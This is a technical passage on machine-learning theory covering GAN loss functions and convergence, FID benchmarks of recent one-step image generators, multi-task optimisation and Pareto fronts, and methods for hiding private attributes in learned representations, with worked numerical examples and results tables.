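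The ordinary loss requires D only to separate real images from generated ones. If a single boundary separates them, G can move all its images to the same place just past it, which causes mode dropping. With pairing, D judges each generated image relative to a real one. Suppose D puts a generated image 2 units on the real side of the boundary. Under the ordinary non-saturating loss, G receives a signal of only 0.12 from that image. If the paired real image is 4 units on the real side, the paired version of the loss gives a signal of 0.88. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima and the pairing loss has none that correspond to mode dropping.

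That proof concerns the shape of the loss and doesn't show that training converges. On the Dirac-GAN, pairing doesn't change the training, because D always gives the data point a score of 0 and L is still f(ψθ) apart from a constant. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the pairing loss alone does not always converge, and that adding R1 or R2 restores local convergence. The data distribution is still a solution. When p_g equals p_data, the score differences are positive as often as negative, and since f is concave, D can do no better than give every image the same score.

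They tested four versions of the loss on stacked digits, which Metz and colleagues had also used, with 1,000 equally common combinations. They used small networks without normalisation layers.

| Loss | Combinations produced | KL(p_g‖p_data) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Pairing, R1 only | Training diverged | – |
| Ordinary, R1 only | Training diverged | – |

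A generator that spread its samples evenly over 693 combinations would have a KL divergence of 0.37, so the ordinary loss also covered its combinations unevenly. Training diverged with R1 alone, which does not contradict the convergence theorem because the theorem applies only near the solution. Early in training, the real and generated images are far apart, and a penalty on real images hardly restricts D's slope at the generated ones, where the slope exploded. Changing γ from 0.1 to 100 did not help. R1 alone did work in the larger experiments by Mescheder and colleagues, so whether it is enough depends on the networks.

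### Fréchet Inception Distance

Nobody can count modes in a collection of ordinary photos, so researchers usually report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and record the activity of one of its last layers as a list of features for each image. They then compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features for each collection:

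FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The formula gives the squared Wasserstein distance between two bell curves with these means and covariances, where moving mass is penalized by the squared distance it travels. With a single feature, it is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, so a generator with the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1 would score 0.25. Lower is better, but a score of zero doesn't mean the distributions are equal. For example, a feature that is always −1 or 1, with equal probability, has the same mean and variance as a standard bell curve.

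Huang and colleagues measured FID on FFHQ-256, a set of 256-by-256-pixel face photos. They started with StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN that depends on many special tricks, removed the tricks, and added their loss and newer network designs. Every version had about 25 million parameters in each network and trained for the same short time.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Without its special features | 12.46 |
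| With pairing loss, R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| With newer residual blocks | 9.95 |
| With grouped convolutions and wider blocks | 7.05 |

After the tricks were removed, the loss accounted for 0.8 of the 5.4 points gained, and changes to the networks accounted for the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made it possible to change the networks. After full training, their model, R3GAN, reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

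### Scaling up, and a loss that moves the solution

ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels is the standard test for larger models. The generator receives a class, such as a breed of dog, and researchers compare 50,000 of its images with the training set. Most recent models generate a compressed version of the image, which a separate pretrained network turns into pixels.

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, built both players from transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Their model, GAT, uses the pairing loss with R1 and R2. Computing the exact penalties takes a lot of computation, so they estimate the slope from how much D's score changes when they add a little noise to the image. Larger versions diverged at a learning rate that suited smaller ones, because the same rate changes a wide network's output more. They fixed this by halving the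 learning rate whenever the width doubled. After 60 epochs (passes through the training data), GAT reached an FID of 2.18, generating each image in a single run of the generator.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, found that plain transformers diverged even with the pairing loss and both penalties. They attribute this to the adversarial loss, which fixes the distribution of the images but not which noise vector becomes which image, so the generator can drift between equally good assignments. To fix the assignment, they added a transport loss, the average squared distance between the noise vector and the image made from it, which requires noise with as many numbers as the image. In theory, exactly one of the generators that reproduce the data has the lowest transport loss.

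The transport loss moves the solution, because at p_g = p_data the adversarial loss is flat but the transport loss still pulls each image towards its noise vector. For example, suppose the noise n follows a standard normal distribution, the data follow the same distribution centred at 4, and the generator outputs n + u. With a linear discriminator, f(t) = t and γ = 1, D's best response gives G the loss (u − 4)²/2, which is lowest at u = 4. Adding a transport loss λu² moves the minimum to 4/(1 + 2λ), which is 2.86 for λ = 0.2 and 3.92 for λ = 0.01.

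The experiments show both effects. Without the transport loss, FID was still above 170 after 20 epochs at all three penalty strengths. With the loss at a constant weight of 0.2, FID reached 29.4 after 100 epochs, and with a weight that fell from 0.2 to 0.01 it reached 8.51. The weight affects the solution, as α does in the utility and privacy game. But the transport loss is there only to keep training stable, so its weight can shrink towards zero as training proceeds. The largest standard version reached an FID of 2.38, and a version with 112 layers reached 1.94.

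Part of the 2.38 comes from classifier guidance, another term that moves the solution. It rewards G for images that a separate classifier confidently assigns to the requested class. A generator that already matched the data could still lower this loss by making every image more typical of its class. Guidance lowered FID from 3.98 to 2.54, and altering the images that D sees lowered it further. A term that moves the solution can therefore still bring an imperfect generator closer to the data, at least as measured by FID.

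### Making the stages of a generator agree

Large GANs often produce preliminary images partway through the generator, and D judges each at its own resolution. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* used these images to train the early layers, which had otherwise contributed little. A later paper by the same three researchers, *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026), showed that the usual method only requires each stage's image to look realistic at its own resolution, so successive stages may produce different images instead of refining one. The difference between a preliminary image and the final one was often more than 80% of the size of the final image.

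Their model, CAT, adds a consistency loss to G's objective, equal to the weighted average squared difference between each preliminary output and the final one. In principle, the data distribution remains a solution, because if every stage produced the same image and those images followed the data distribution, the consistency loss would be zero and D could not tell generated images from real ones at any resolution. But that would require the first quarter of the layers to produce a finished image, which a real network cannot do, so a strong consistency loss restricts the generator. For the smallest model, FID after 20 epochs was 5.43 without the loss, 4.06 with a weight of 0.1 and 4.45 with a weight of 1.

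In May 2026, the largest CAT model reached an FID of 1.56 with one-step generation after 60 epochs of training. Its generator has 960 million parameters and its discriminator has 96 million. With a medium-sized generator, using a larger discriminator lowered FID from 5.11 to 4.28 after 12 epochs. That fits the theory that a discriminator's size limits which differences it can detect, though FID does not distinguish gains in diversity from gains in image quality.

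### One-step models without an opponent

Several methods from 2026 train a one-step generator without a discriminator. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones in the feature space of a frozen network. An algorithm finds a plan for moving the first batch onto the second with small total movement, as in the Wasserstein distance. Each generated image moves a small way towards its targets, and a correction keeps the generated images from crowding together. G then learns to output the moved images by ordinary regression. The paper's model, W-Flow, reached a score of 1.29 in May 2026.

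Two later methods improved the plan. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) can weight the real images in a batch unequally, since a small batch rarely represents the data well. It reached 1.22 in September. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (Liang, Huang and Ling, 2026) introduced TDAC. Every update changes all of G's images at once, so some sets of movements are harder to learn than others. TDAC chooses movements that need small parameter changes and still make enough progress towards the data. It reached 1.05 in October.

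Training without an opponent avoids the rotation between two players, but it can still stop before the generated distribution matches the data. Han and colleagues point out that the movements in their method are zero everywhere only when the two distributions are equal. Shen and colleagues reply that training uses only the movements at points where generated images lie. For example, if the data are split evenly between −1 and 1 and every generated point is at 0, the pulls from the two sides cancel and nothing moves. Shen and colleagues give conditions that rule this out, including that the generated distribution keeps covering the data throughout training.

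### Adversarial training as a finishing step

Some of the best results now come from starting with a trained diffusion or flow model and adding a discriminator only at the end of training. In *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a three-step generator, FiST, to imitate a many-step model, then trained it against a discriminator, with a learning rate for D four times that for G. The adversarial phase lowered FID from 5.23 to 1.11, and a one-step version reached 1.47. The discriminator used features from a frozen network, and the result depended heavily on the choice of network. In one test with weaker pretrained networks throughout, adversarial training did not help and FID stayed above 8.

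A discriminator can also improve a model without reducing its number of steps. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ten epochs of adversarial training lowered the guided FID of SiT, a many-step model, from 2.06 to 1.53. The method needed no gradient penalties and set the weight of the transport loss to zero to avoid the bias. In text-to-image generation, *ROAD* (2026) reports that a GAN loss alone turned a large diffusion model into a one-step generator with an FID of 11.03, better than competing methods that combine several losses. That score comes from a different test, so it is not comparable with the ImageNet scores.

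| Model | Type | Network passes per image | FID on ImageNet-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial flow model | GAN with transport loss | 1 | 2.38 |
| GAT | GAN | 1 | 2.18 |
| CAT | GAN with consistency loss | 1 | 1.56 |
| W-Flow | Regression on planned movements | 1 | 1.29 |
| UOT-GF (Shen and colleagues) | Regression on planned movements | 1 | 1.22 |
| TDAC | Regression on planned movements | 1 | 1.05 |
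| FiST | Imitation, then adversarial training | 3 | 1.11 |
| GenFirst | Many-step model | 500 | 0.97 |

GANs trained from scratch are therefore close to the best one-step models but no longer lead them. Small gaps in this table mean little, because the models differ in size, training time and pretrained components, and researchers often report the checkpoint with the lowest FID. FID also favours some methods over others. Hyun and colleagues point out in the GAT paper that StyleGAN-XL, an earlier GAN with an FID of 2.30, used a discriminator pretrained on ImageNet, which lowers FID more than it improves the images.

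Training directly on Fréchet distances lowers FID further. Xu and Wang list one-step generators trained this way that score 0.72, better than any many-step model in their comparison. One of them comes from *AdvFD* (2026), which adds features learned by an adversary to the fixed ones. A low FID may reflect only a good fit to Inception's features, so *AdvFD* also reports distances in the feature spaces of three networks not used in training. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses a different distance, unrelated to its training loss, on which a fresh sample of real images scores 1 and the best one-step generator scored 1.30.

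## Training one network for two fixed goals

Ordinary training for two tasks, such as predicting from a photo whether a person is smiling and how old they are, minimises a weighted sum of their losses, L₁ + λL₂. The weight λ sets how much the second task counts.

### The weight and the frontier

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and the first task needs w = 1 while the second needs w = −1. The weighted sum is

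(w − 1)² + λ(w + 1)²

Its slope, 2(w − 1) + 2λ(w + 1), is zero at w = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

| λ | w | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | −0.8 | 3.24 | 0.04 |

With learning rate h, each gradient step multiplies the difference between w and the solution by 1 − 2h(1 + λ). For λ = 3 and h = 0.1 this factor is 0.2, so if w starts at 1 and the solution is −0.5, the next three values are −0.2, −0.44 and −0.488. At this λ, training moves straight to the solution if h is below 0.125, overshoots but still converges if h is between 0.125 and 0.25, and diverges if h is above 0.25. It never circles the solution as G and D do, because there is only one function to minimize.

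The solutions in the table lie on a frontier, or Pareto front, which consists of the solutions that no other solution dominates. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard definition, in which one solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every loss and better on at least one. For example, w = 0, with losses of 1 and 1, dominates w = 2, with losses of 1 and 9. Every w between −1 and 1 is on the frontier, since moving in either direction makes one loss worse.

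If both weights are positive, the minimum of a weighted sum is on the frontier, because any solution that dominated it would have a lower sum. The weight λ is the rate at which the first loss rises as the second falls. At w = −0.5, λ = 3, so a small further move adds three units to the first loss for every unit it takes off the second. If both losses are convex, every point on the frontier is the solution for some λ, so trying enough weights traces the whole curve.

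The frontier depends on the network as well as the tasks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studied linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, one network can do as well on each task as a network trained only on that task. The frontier is then a single point, and any λ reaches it.

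### Different scales and conflicting gradients

If the second loss is in units that make it 100 times larger, equal weights act like λ = 100, and w ends at −0.98. The gradient of the larger loss dominates the sum, even though nobody chose to prioritize its task. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 19 different sets of weights and found that the best sets kept the tasks' gradients similar in size.

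Gradients can also point in opposing directions. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu et al., 2020) calls two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Conflict alone does no harm, because the summed gradient still gives the right direction for lowering the summed loss. The paper argues that conflict becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves steeply. A step then helps the task with the larger gradient less than the gradients predict, and hurts the other task more.

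Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and does the same for g₂ with the roles reversed. Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (0, 1), and a small step against it lowers the second loss but leaves the first unchanged. PCGrad changes the gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and a step against their sum, (0.5, 1.5), lowers both losses.

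The drawback is that the learning rate can determine where PCGrad stops. In the example with one weight, the two slopes have opposite signs between w = −1 and w = 1, so each projection leaves zero and PCGrad stops. From w = 1.5, it takes one step to 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.1, or to 0.3 with a learning rate of 0.2, and stays there. Both points are on the frontier. Yu and colleagues proved that with two convex losses PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the sum or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They expect the second case to be rare in practice, because the gradients of small random batches are noisy. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general.

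### Frontier points that no weight reaches

When the losses are not convex, minimizing a weighted sum can miss most of the frontier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example with losses cos x and sin x, where x lies between 0 and π/2. Every x gives a point on the frontier, a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. The sum cos x + λ sin x is lowest at x = π/2 if λ is below 1 and at x = 0 if λ is above 1. No weight leads to a compromise such as x = π/4, where both losses are 0.71.

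Hu and colleagues showed that this also happens with data from a real robot arm. They trained a linear network with one hidden unit to predict three of the arm's torques and tried 100,000 random weightings of the tasks. The solutions clustered where the network did well on only one or two of the three tasks. Two versions of MGDA, a method that looks for a direction that improves every task, found balanced solutions that none of the weightings had reached.

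One way around the problem is to train two networks and choose between them at random for each input. Each expected loss is then a weighted average of the two networks' losses, so varying the probabilities fills in the straight line between them and makes the frontier convex. Choosing x = 0 or x = π/2 with equal probability gives expected losses of 0.5 each, lower than the 0.71 each of the fixed compromise. This may not help if every output has to meet a limit on the second loss, because half of the outputs would have a second loss of 1.

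The other approach is to change how the losses are combined. Chebyshev scalarisation minimises the largest weighted gap between a loss and the best value it could reach alone. In the example, with equal weights, this gives x = π/4. In *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026) used a smooth version of this and an ordinary weighted sum to train a single network for many trade-offs. The network receives the weights as an extra input, and each batch uses a new random set of weights, so a user can move along the frontier without retraining. Their guarantee covers only stationary points, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero, and these points may not be on the frontier.

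### Constraints instead of weights

A weight sets an exchange rate, while people often want a certain level. In the first example, someone who wants the second loss to be at most 0.25 has to discover that λ = 3 achieves this. Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit directly:

minimise L₁ subject to L₂ ≤ ε

The Lagrangian method turns this into L₁ + λ(L₂ − ε) and updates λ during training. After each step, λ rises in proportion to L₂ − ε if L₂ is above the limit ε, and falls, but never below zero, if L₂ is under it. With ε = 0.25, w settles at −0.5 and λ at 3. With ε = 0.04, they settle at −0.8 and 9.

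Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with the Lagrangian method on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. Of the weights that met the 70% minimum, the one closest to it gave an accuracy of 74%. With the same 20 values as learning rates for λ, the Lagrangian method hit the target 15 times and reached an accuracy of 84%. A finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt takes a full training run. In another test, which required half of a network's parameters to be zero, finding a fixed weight took seven runs.

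The Lagrangian method does bring back a game, because the updates to λ increase the same function that the updates to the network decrease. In the first example, the eigenvalues at the solution for ε = 0.25 are −0.13 and −7.87, so training converges without circling. For cos x and sin x with a limit of 0.5, they are 0.58 ± 0.65i, so training spirals away from the solution. Ramirez and colleagues found that damping the updates to λ restores convergence. They also acknowledge that a limit met on the training data may not hold on new data, and that a weight is the better choice when a preference has no natural threshold.

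### Gradient methods against a well-tuned sum

In its first results, PCGrad gained more than 30 percentage points on some reinforcement-learning tasks. Later studies compared it more fairly with the weighted sum. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, using PCGrad, MGDA and three other specialised methods. They traced the weighted sum's frontier by varying the share of French from 10% to 90%, and the results of all five methods fell on that curve. Computing a separate gradient for each task cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using that computation for a deeper model instead moved the whole frontier closer to the origin.

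*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) went further and found that a plain, unweighted sum of the task losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat the specialised methods. The experiments of Yang and colleagues suggest that this depends on the tasks. They measured how much worse one shared network did than separate networks, averaged over tasks, so negative numbers mean that the shared network did better.

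| Method | Driving (NuScenes) | Streets (CityScapes) | Rooms (NYUv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.1% | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| Best of 20 sets of weights | −0.4% | −1.4% | −6.7% |
| PCGrad | 4.4% | 10.1% | −1.0% |
| Best of ten specialised methods | 0.6% | −0.9% | −6.4% |
| AutoScale | −0.4% | 0.0% | −5.7% |

The best fixed weights beat all ten specialised methods on every dataset, but they had the advantage of being chosen from 20 attempts. On NuScenes, where a run takes 156 hours, the search would take about 130 days on the same hardware. AutoScale, Yang and colleagues' method, sets the weights during the first fifth of a single run and then keeps them fixed. The version in the table picks weights that lower the condition number of the tasks' gradients, a measure of how unstable training is. It rescales the gradients without changing their directions, and its results came close to those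 of the searched weights.

*Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results for another gradient method, but its weighted-sum baseline gives every task the same weight. Average scores also don't reveal the weakness of weighted sums that Hu and colleagues found. If scores change in proportion to losses, a weighted sum can always reach the solution with the best average, so ranking methods by their average does not reward balanced solutions that only other methods find. For someone who cares mainly about the average, a tuned weighted sum is the baseline that other methods need to beat.

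### Hiding an attribute with a formula

Hiding a private attribute can be one of the two fixed goals if a formula measures how much the representation Z depends on the attribute S. The encoder E and task head T then minimise the task loss plus λ times this measure.

The simplest measure is the difference between the average Z of the two groups, S = 0 and S = 1, but it misses any dependence between Z and S that leaves the averages equal. For example, if Z is always 0 when S = 0, and is −1 or 1 with equal probability when S = 1, both averages are 0, yet anyone who sees Z knows S.

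The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two values are:

MMD² = Mean k(z₁, z₁′) + Mean k(z₀, z₀′) − 2 Mean k(z₁, z₀)

Here z₁ and z₁′ are independent draws from the group with S = 1, and z₀ and z₀′ from the group with S = 0. The MMD is large if values within a group resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other group. With a Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = e^(−(z − z′)²/2σ²), the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The width σ determines which differences affect the MMD most, as the example shows.

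| Kernel | MMD² in the example |
|---|---|
| Product, zz′ | 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 0.00007 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.35 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 1.50 |

The product kernel compares only averages. With σ = 10 the penalty is almost zero although an attacker would be right every time, so a small MMD does not by itself limit leakage. With σ = 0.1 the penalty is large but nearly flat. Moving the points at −1 and 1 towards 0 changes it at a rate of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so the encoder gets no useful signal. A generator has much the same problem when its images do not overlap with the data.

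The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends the idea to attributes with many values, such as age, by adding a second kernel l for S:

HSIC = Mean[k(z, z′) l(s, s′)] + Mean[k(z, z′)] Mean[l(s, s′)] − 2 Mean[k(z, z′) l(s, s″)]

The pairs (z, s), (z′, s′) and (z″, s″) belong to three people drawn at random. HSIC is positive if people with similar representations tend to have similar attributes. If both kernels are Gaussian, HSIC is zero only if Z and S are independent. If both are product kernels, it detects only linear dependence. For an evenly split yes-or-no attribute and l(s, s′) = ss′, HSIC equals MMD²/16, so it misses the same differences between the two groups as MMD.

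Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, use a related measure, the characteristic function distance. For a random number t, they average cos(tz) and sin(tz) over each group, then compare the averages over many values of t. If t follows a normal distribution, the distance is zero only when the groups' distributions match. For the two groups in the example, this gives 0.35 again, because the distance is equivalent to the MMD with a Gaussian kernel. In training, they push each group towards the same standard normal distribution instead of towards each other, which is more stable but constrains the shape of Z more than hiding S requires. They chose a formula over an adversary because adversarial training can be unstable, and because a representation that defeats one adversary may not defeat a stronger one.

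### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

A representation can also be edited after training, without gradient steps. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, under any convex loss, no linear classifier can predict S from Z better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average Z. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score at the group's average Z, so equal averages give every group the same average score. If the loss is convex, variation around that score cannot lower the average loss.

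LEACE makes the averages equal while changing Z as little as possible. It rescales Z so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, removes the directions correlated with S, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no attribute, it removes a single direction. Suppose Z has two coordinates with correlation 0.5, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and only the first is correlated with S. Deleting the first coordinate would change Z by an average squared distance of 1. LEACE instead replaces it with half the second coordinate, which is the best linear guess of the first from the second, and this reduces the change to 0.75.

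In a test on short biographies, LEACE removed gender from the representations of BERT, a language model. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE replaces the adversarial game with a formula, which is possible when the opponent is linear, and it was about 100 times faster than a method that plays the game against a linear opponent.

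LEACE does nothing to the example with values of −1, 0 and 1, because the averages are already equal, so a nonlinear attacker would still recover S perfectly. Kernel methods extend erasure to some nonlinear attackers, but according to *LEACE*, erasing what one kernel can detect does not reliably hide it from other kernels. LEACE's guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem that arises when the attribute is associated with the wanted label. In its set of 19,237 chest X-rays, Y is whether the patient has a collapsed lung and S is whether they have a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a linear score for the diagnosis is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.88 for patients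 with a tube and 0.11 for those without, so erasure has to remove a gap of 0.77. If erasure keeps the two diagnoses one unit apart in both groups, it must lower the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77 relative to patients with the same diagnosis and no tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then tell from the score whether the patient has a tube.

He and colleagues proved that if Y and S are associated, no representation that keeps a linear signal for Y can have equal averages both overall and among people with the same Y. In their experiments on erased X-ray representations, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack did worse than guessing the tube from the diagnosis alone. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each diagnosis, which removes at most two directions. It recovered most of the accuracy that a linear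 classifier lost under LEACE, but it does not remove what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube or protect against nonlinear attackers.

### Why researchers turn to a learned opponent

The mutual information I(S;Z) is zero only when Z and S are independent, so it captures any dependence the kernel misses, and it has no width to choose. But computing it requires the probability of each Z within each group, and nobody has a usable formula for these probabilities when a deep network produces Z. Estimating them by counting samples does not work either. If Z has 20 coordinates and each is divided into 10 ranges, there are 10^20 cells, and almost every sample will be alone in its cell. Each occupied cell then seems to determine S, so the estimate is close to its maximum even if Z and S are independent.

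A classifier avoids the need for a formula because its average cross-entropy in predicting S from Z can be estimated from samples. For the best possible classifier, this cross-entropy equals H(S) − I(S;Z). *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) showed that an encoder trained against such a classifier therefore minimises the mutual information, in that paper subject to a limit on how far the representation may depart from the original data. A real adversary approximates the best classifier and has to keep learning as the encoder changes.

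## The utility and privacy game: its objective and its solution

In the utility and privacy game, the encoder E and the task head T, which predicts the wanted label Y from the representation Z, play against the adversary A, which predicts the private attribute S from Z. Training looks for

min over E and T of max over A of [L_task(E, T) − α L_adv(E, A)]

L_task is T's average cross-entropy on Y, and L_adv is A's average cross-entropy on S. L_adv is subtracted, so A raises the whole expression by lowering L_adv. The weight α again sets how much hiding S counts.

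*Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) uses this objective to remove a chosen factor from data, such as the lighting in photos of faces. Its encoder receives S as an extra input, so it can brighten a photo labelled as dark. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) addresses privacy, since someone might work out a user's age from the list of features that a face-recognition system stores for each user. *Can we Generalize and Distribute Private Representation Learning?* (Azam, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2022) extends the game to several task heads and several adversaries by using a weighted sum of their losses.

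### One round of training

1. Draw a batch of photos with known labels Y and S.
2. Compute Z for each photo with E.
3. Compute T's loss on Y and A's loss on S.
4. Move T's parameters one step down the gradient of L_task, and A's one step down the gradient of L_adv.
5. Move E's parameters one step down the gradient of L_task − α L_adv.

Ordinary software for training networks moves every parameter down the gradient of one total loss. It can't carry out steps 4 and 5 together, because E and A need opposite signs for the same loss. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a gradient reversal layer, a layer without parameters between E and A. It passes Z to A unchanged in the forward pass, and in the backward pass it multiplies the gradient from A by −α before passing it to E. They describe the layer as a "pseudo-function" R with R(Z)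 = Z and slope −α. No actual function has both properties, since the slope of R(Z) = Z is 1.

For example, E might encode a photo of a smiling man as the single number Z = 1. T gives smiling a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−Z)) = 0.73, and A gives male a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2Z)) = 0.88. The slope of T's loss with respect to Z is −0.269 and the slope of A's loss is −0.238, so raising Z would lower both losses. With α = 0.5, the layer turns −0.238 into +0.119. E receives a total of −0.150, so its step raises Z, though less than T's loss alone would. With α = 2, the total is +0.208, so the step lowers Z, which increases T's loss.

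A updates its parameters with the full gradient of L_adv, whatever the value of α. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) presents a later version of the method in which the layer multiplies the gradient only by −1, so α has to be applied in the loss, where it also scales A's steps. A's best response is the same in both versions, but A learns more slowly in the later one when α is small.

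With a reversal layer, all three networks update simultaneously. They could instead take turns, as in GAN training. Xie and colleagues chose the layer because it keeps the encoder and the adversary synchronized, though they acknowledge that taking turns gives more control over the balance between them. Simultaneous updates have a drawback in the two-parameter GAN, where they spiral away from the solution.

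### Why domain adaptation needs only a simple opponent

Ganin and Lempitsky's goal was domain adaptation, not privacy. In domain adaptation, a classifier is trained on one collection of labeled images, such as computer-generated ones, and has to work on another collection that has no labels, such as real photos. Their "private attribute" was the domain, meaning which collection an image came from. If a domain classifier can't tell the two collections apart by their features, a label predictor trained on one is more likely to work on the other.

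In their analysis, a label predictor's error on the new domain is at most its error on the old one, plus half a certain distance between the domains, plus a constant. The distance counts only differences between the domains that can show up as a disagreement between two possible label predictors. A domain classifier is therefore strong enough if it can express any such disagreement, for example by joining two copies of the label predictor to a small extra network.

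A later attacker has no such limit. Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, point out that domain adaptation only requires keeping a relatively simple classifier's accuracy low during training. Privacy requires that much deeper classifiers also fail, even when they train on Z after the encoder is fixed.

### The best adversary and what the encoder minimises

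As in the GAN proof, the solution follows from the opponents' best responses. Fix E and consider all the records with the same representation z. Let p(s|z) be the share of them with S = s. If A outputs the probabilities q(s) for these records, its average loss on them is

−Σ p(s|z) ln q(s) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) is the entropy of p(s|z). Only the KL divergence depends on A, and it is zero when q equals p. The best adversary therefore outputs p(S|Z), and by the same argument the best task head outputs p(Y|Z).

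With these outputs, A's average loss is H(S) − I(S;Z) and T's is H(Y) − I(Y;Z). Putting both into the objective gives

−I(Y;Z) + α I(S;Z) + [H(Y) − α H(S)]

The part in square brackets depends on the population and not on E. The encoder therefore minimises −I(Y;Z) + α I(S;Z), so it keeps information about Y, while each unit of information about S adds α to its loss.

A real adversary A does not match p(S|Z) exactly, so its loss exceeds the minimum by the average KL divergence between p(S|Z) and its prediction. H(S) minus A's loss is therefore a lower bound on the leakage, and training against a weak adversary makes E look more private than it is.

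Minimising mutual information is reasonable even if the eventual attacker has a different goal. In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) proved that, for any loss function that never exceeds L, seeing Z lowers an attacker's average loss by at most 2√2 L √I(S;Z). The bound can be loose. If S is a fair bit and Z matches it 64% of the time, I(S;Z) is 0.040, so the bound allows a gain in accuracy of 0.56, but the actual gain over guessing without Z is 0.14.

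### A GAN in which both distributions move

Suppose S is a yes-or-no attribute and half the population has each value. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of Z in the two groups. The best adversary gives S = 1 a probability of

p₁(z) / (p₀(z) + p₁(z))

This is the formula for the best discriminator, with the two groups in place of data and generated images. If the groups are the same size, S replaces the fair coin flip that decides which distribution a sample comes from, so the leakage I(S;Z) is JSD(p₀, p₁). The privacy half of the game is therefore a GAN that compares two groups of people. If the groups differ in size, the leakage is a weighted JSD, and its maximum is H(S) instead of ln 2, which is 0.33 nats for an attribute that 10% of people have.

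Pittaluga and colleagues note that the encoder, unlike a GAN's generator, controls both distributions. In a GAN, the average over real images doesn't depend on G, so training G can change only p_g. Here E produces Z for both groups, so both averages in A's loss depend on E. If one group's representations all lie at 0 and the other's at 10, E can equalise them by moving both to 3 or any other number, and A's loss is the same whichever number it uses. Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) write in *Optimal Obfuscation Mechanisms via Machine Learning* that a GAN's generator has to imitate a distribution, while a network that hides data has to "invent" one.

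### An example with two bits

Let Y and S be fair bits that agree 80% of the time, and suppose E receives both and outputs one bit, Z. If Z = Y, T is right every time and A is right 80% of the time. E can lower A's accuracy by flipping Y some of the time. Flipping Y when it differs from S would make Z equal S, so E flips Y only when Y = S, with probability q.

Z then equals Y with probability 1 − 0.8q and equals S with probability 0.8(1 − q).

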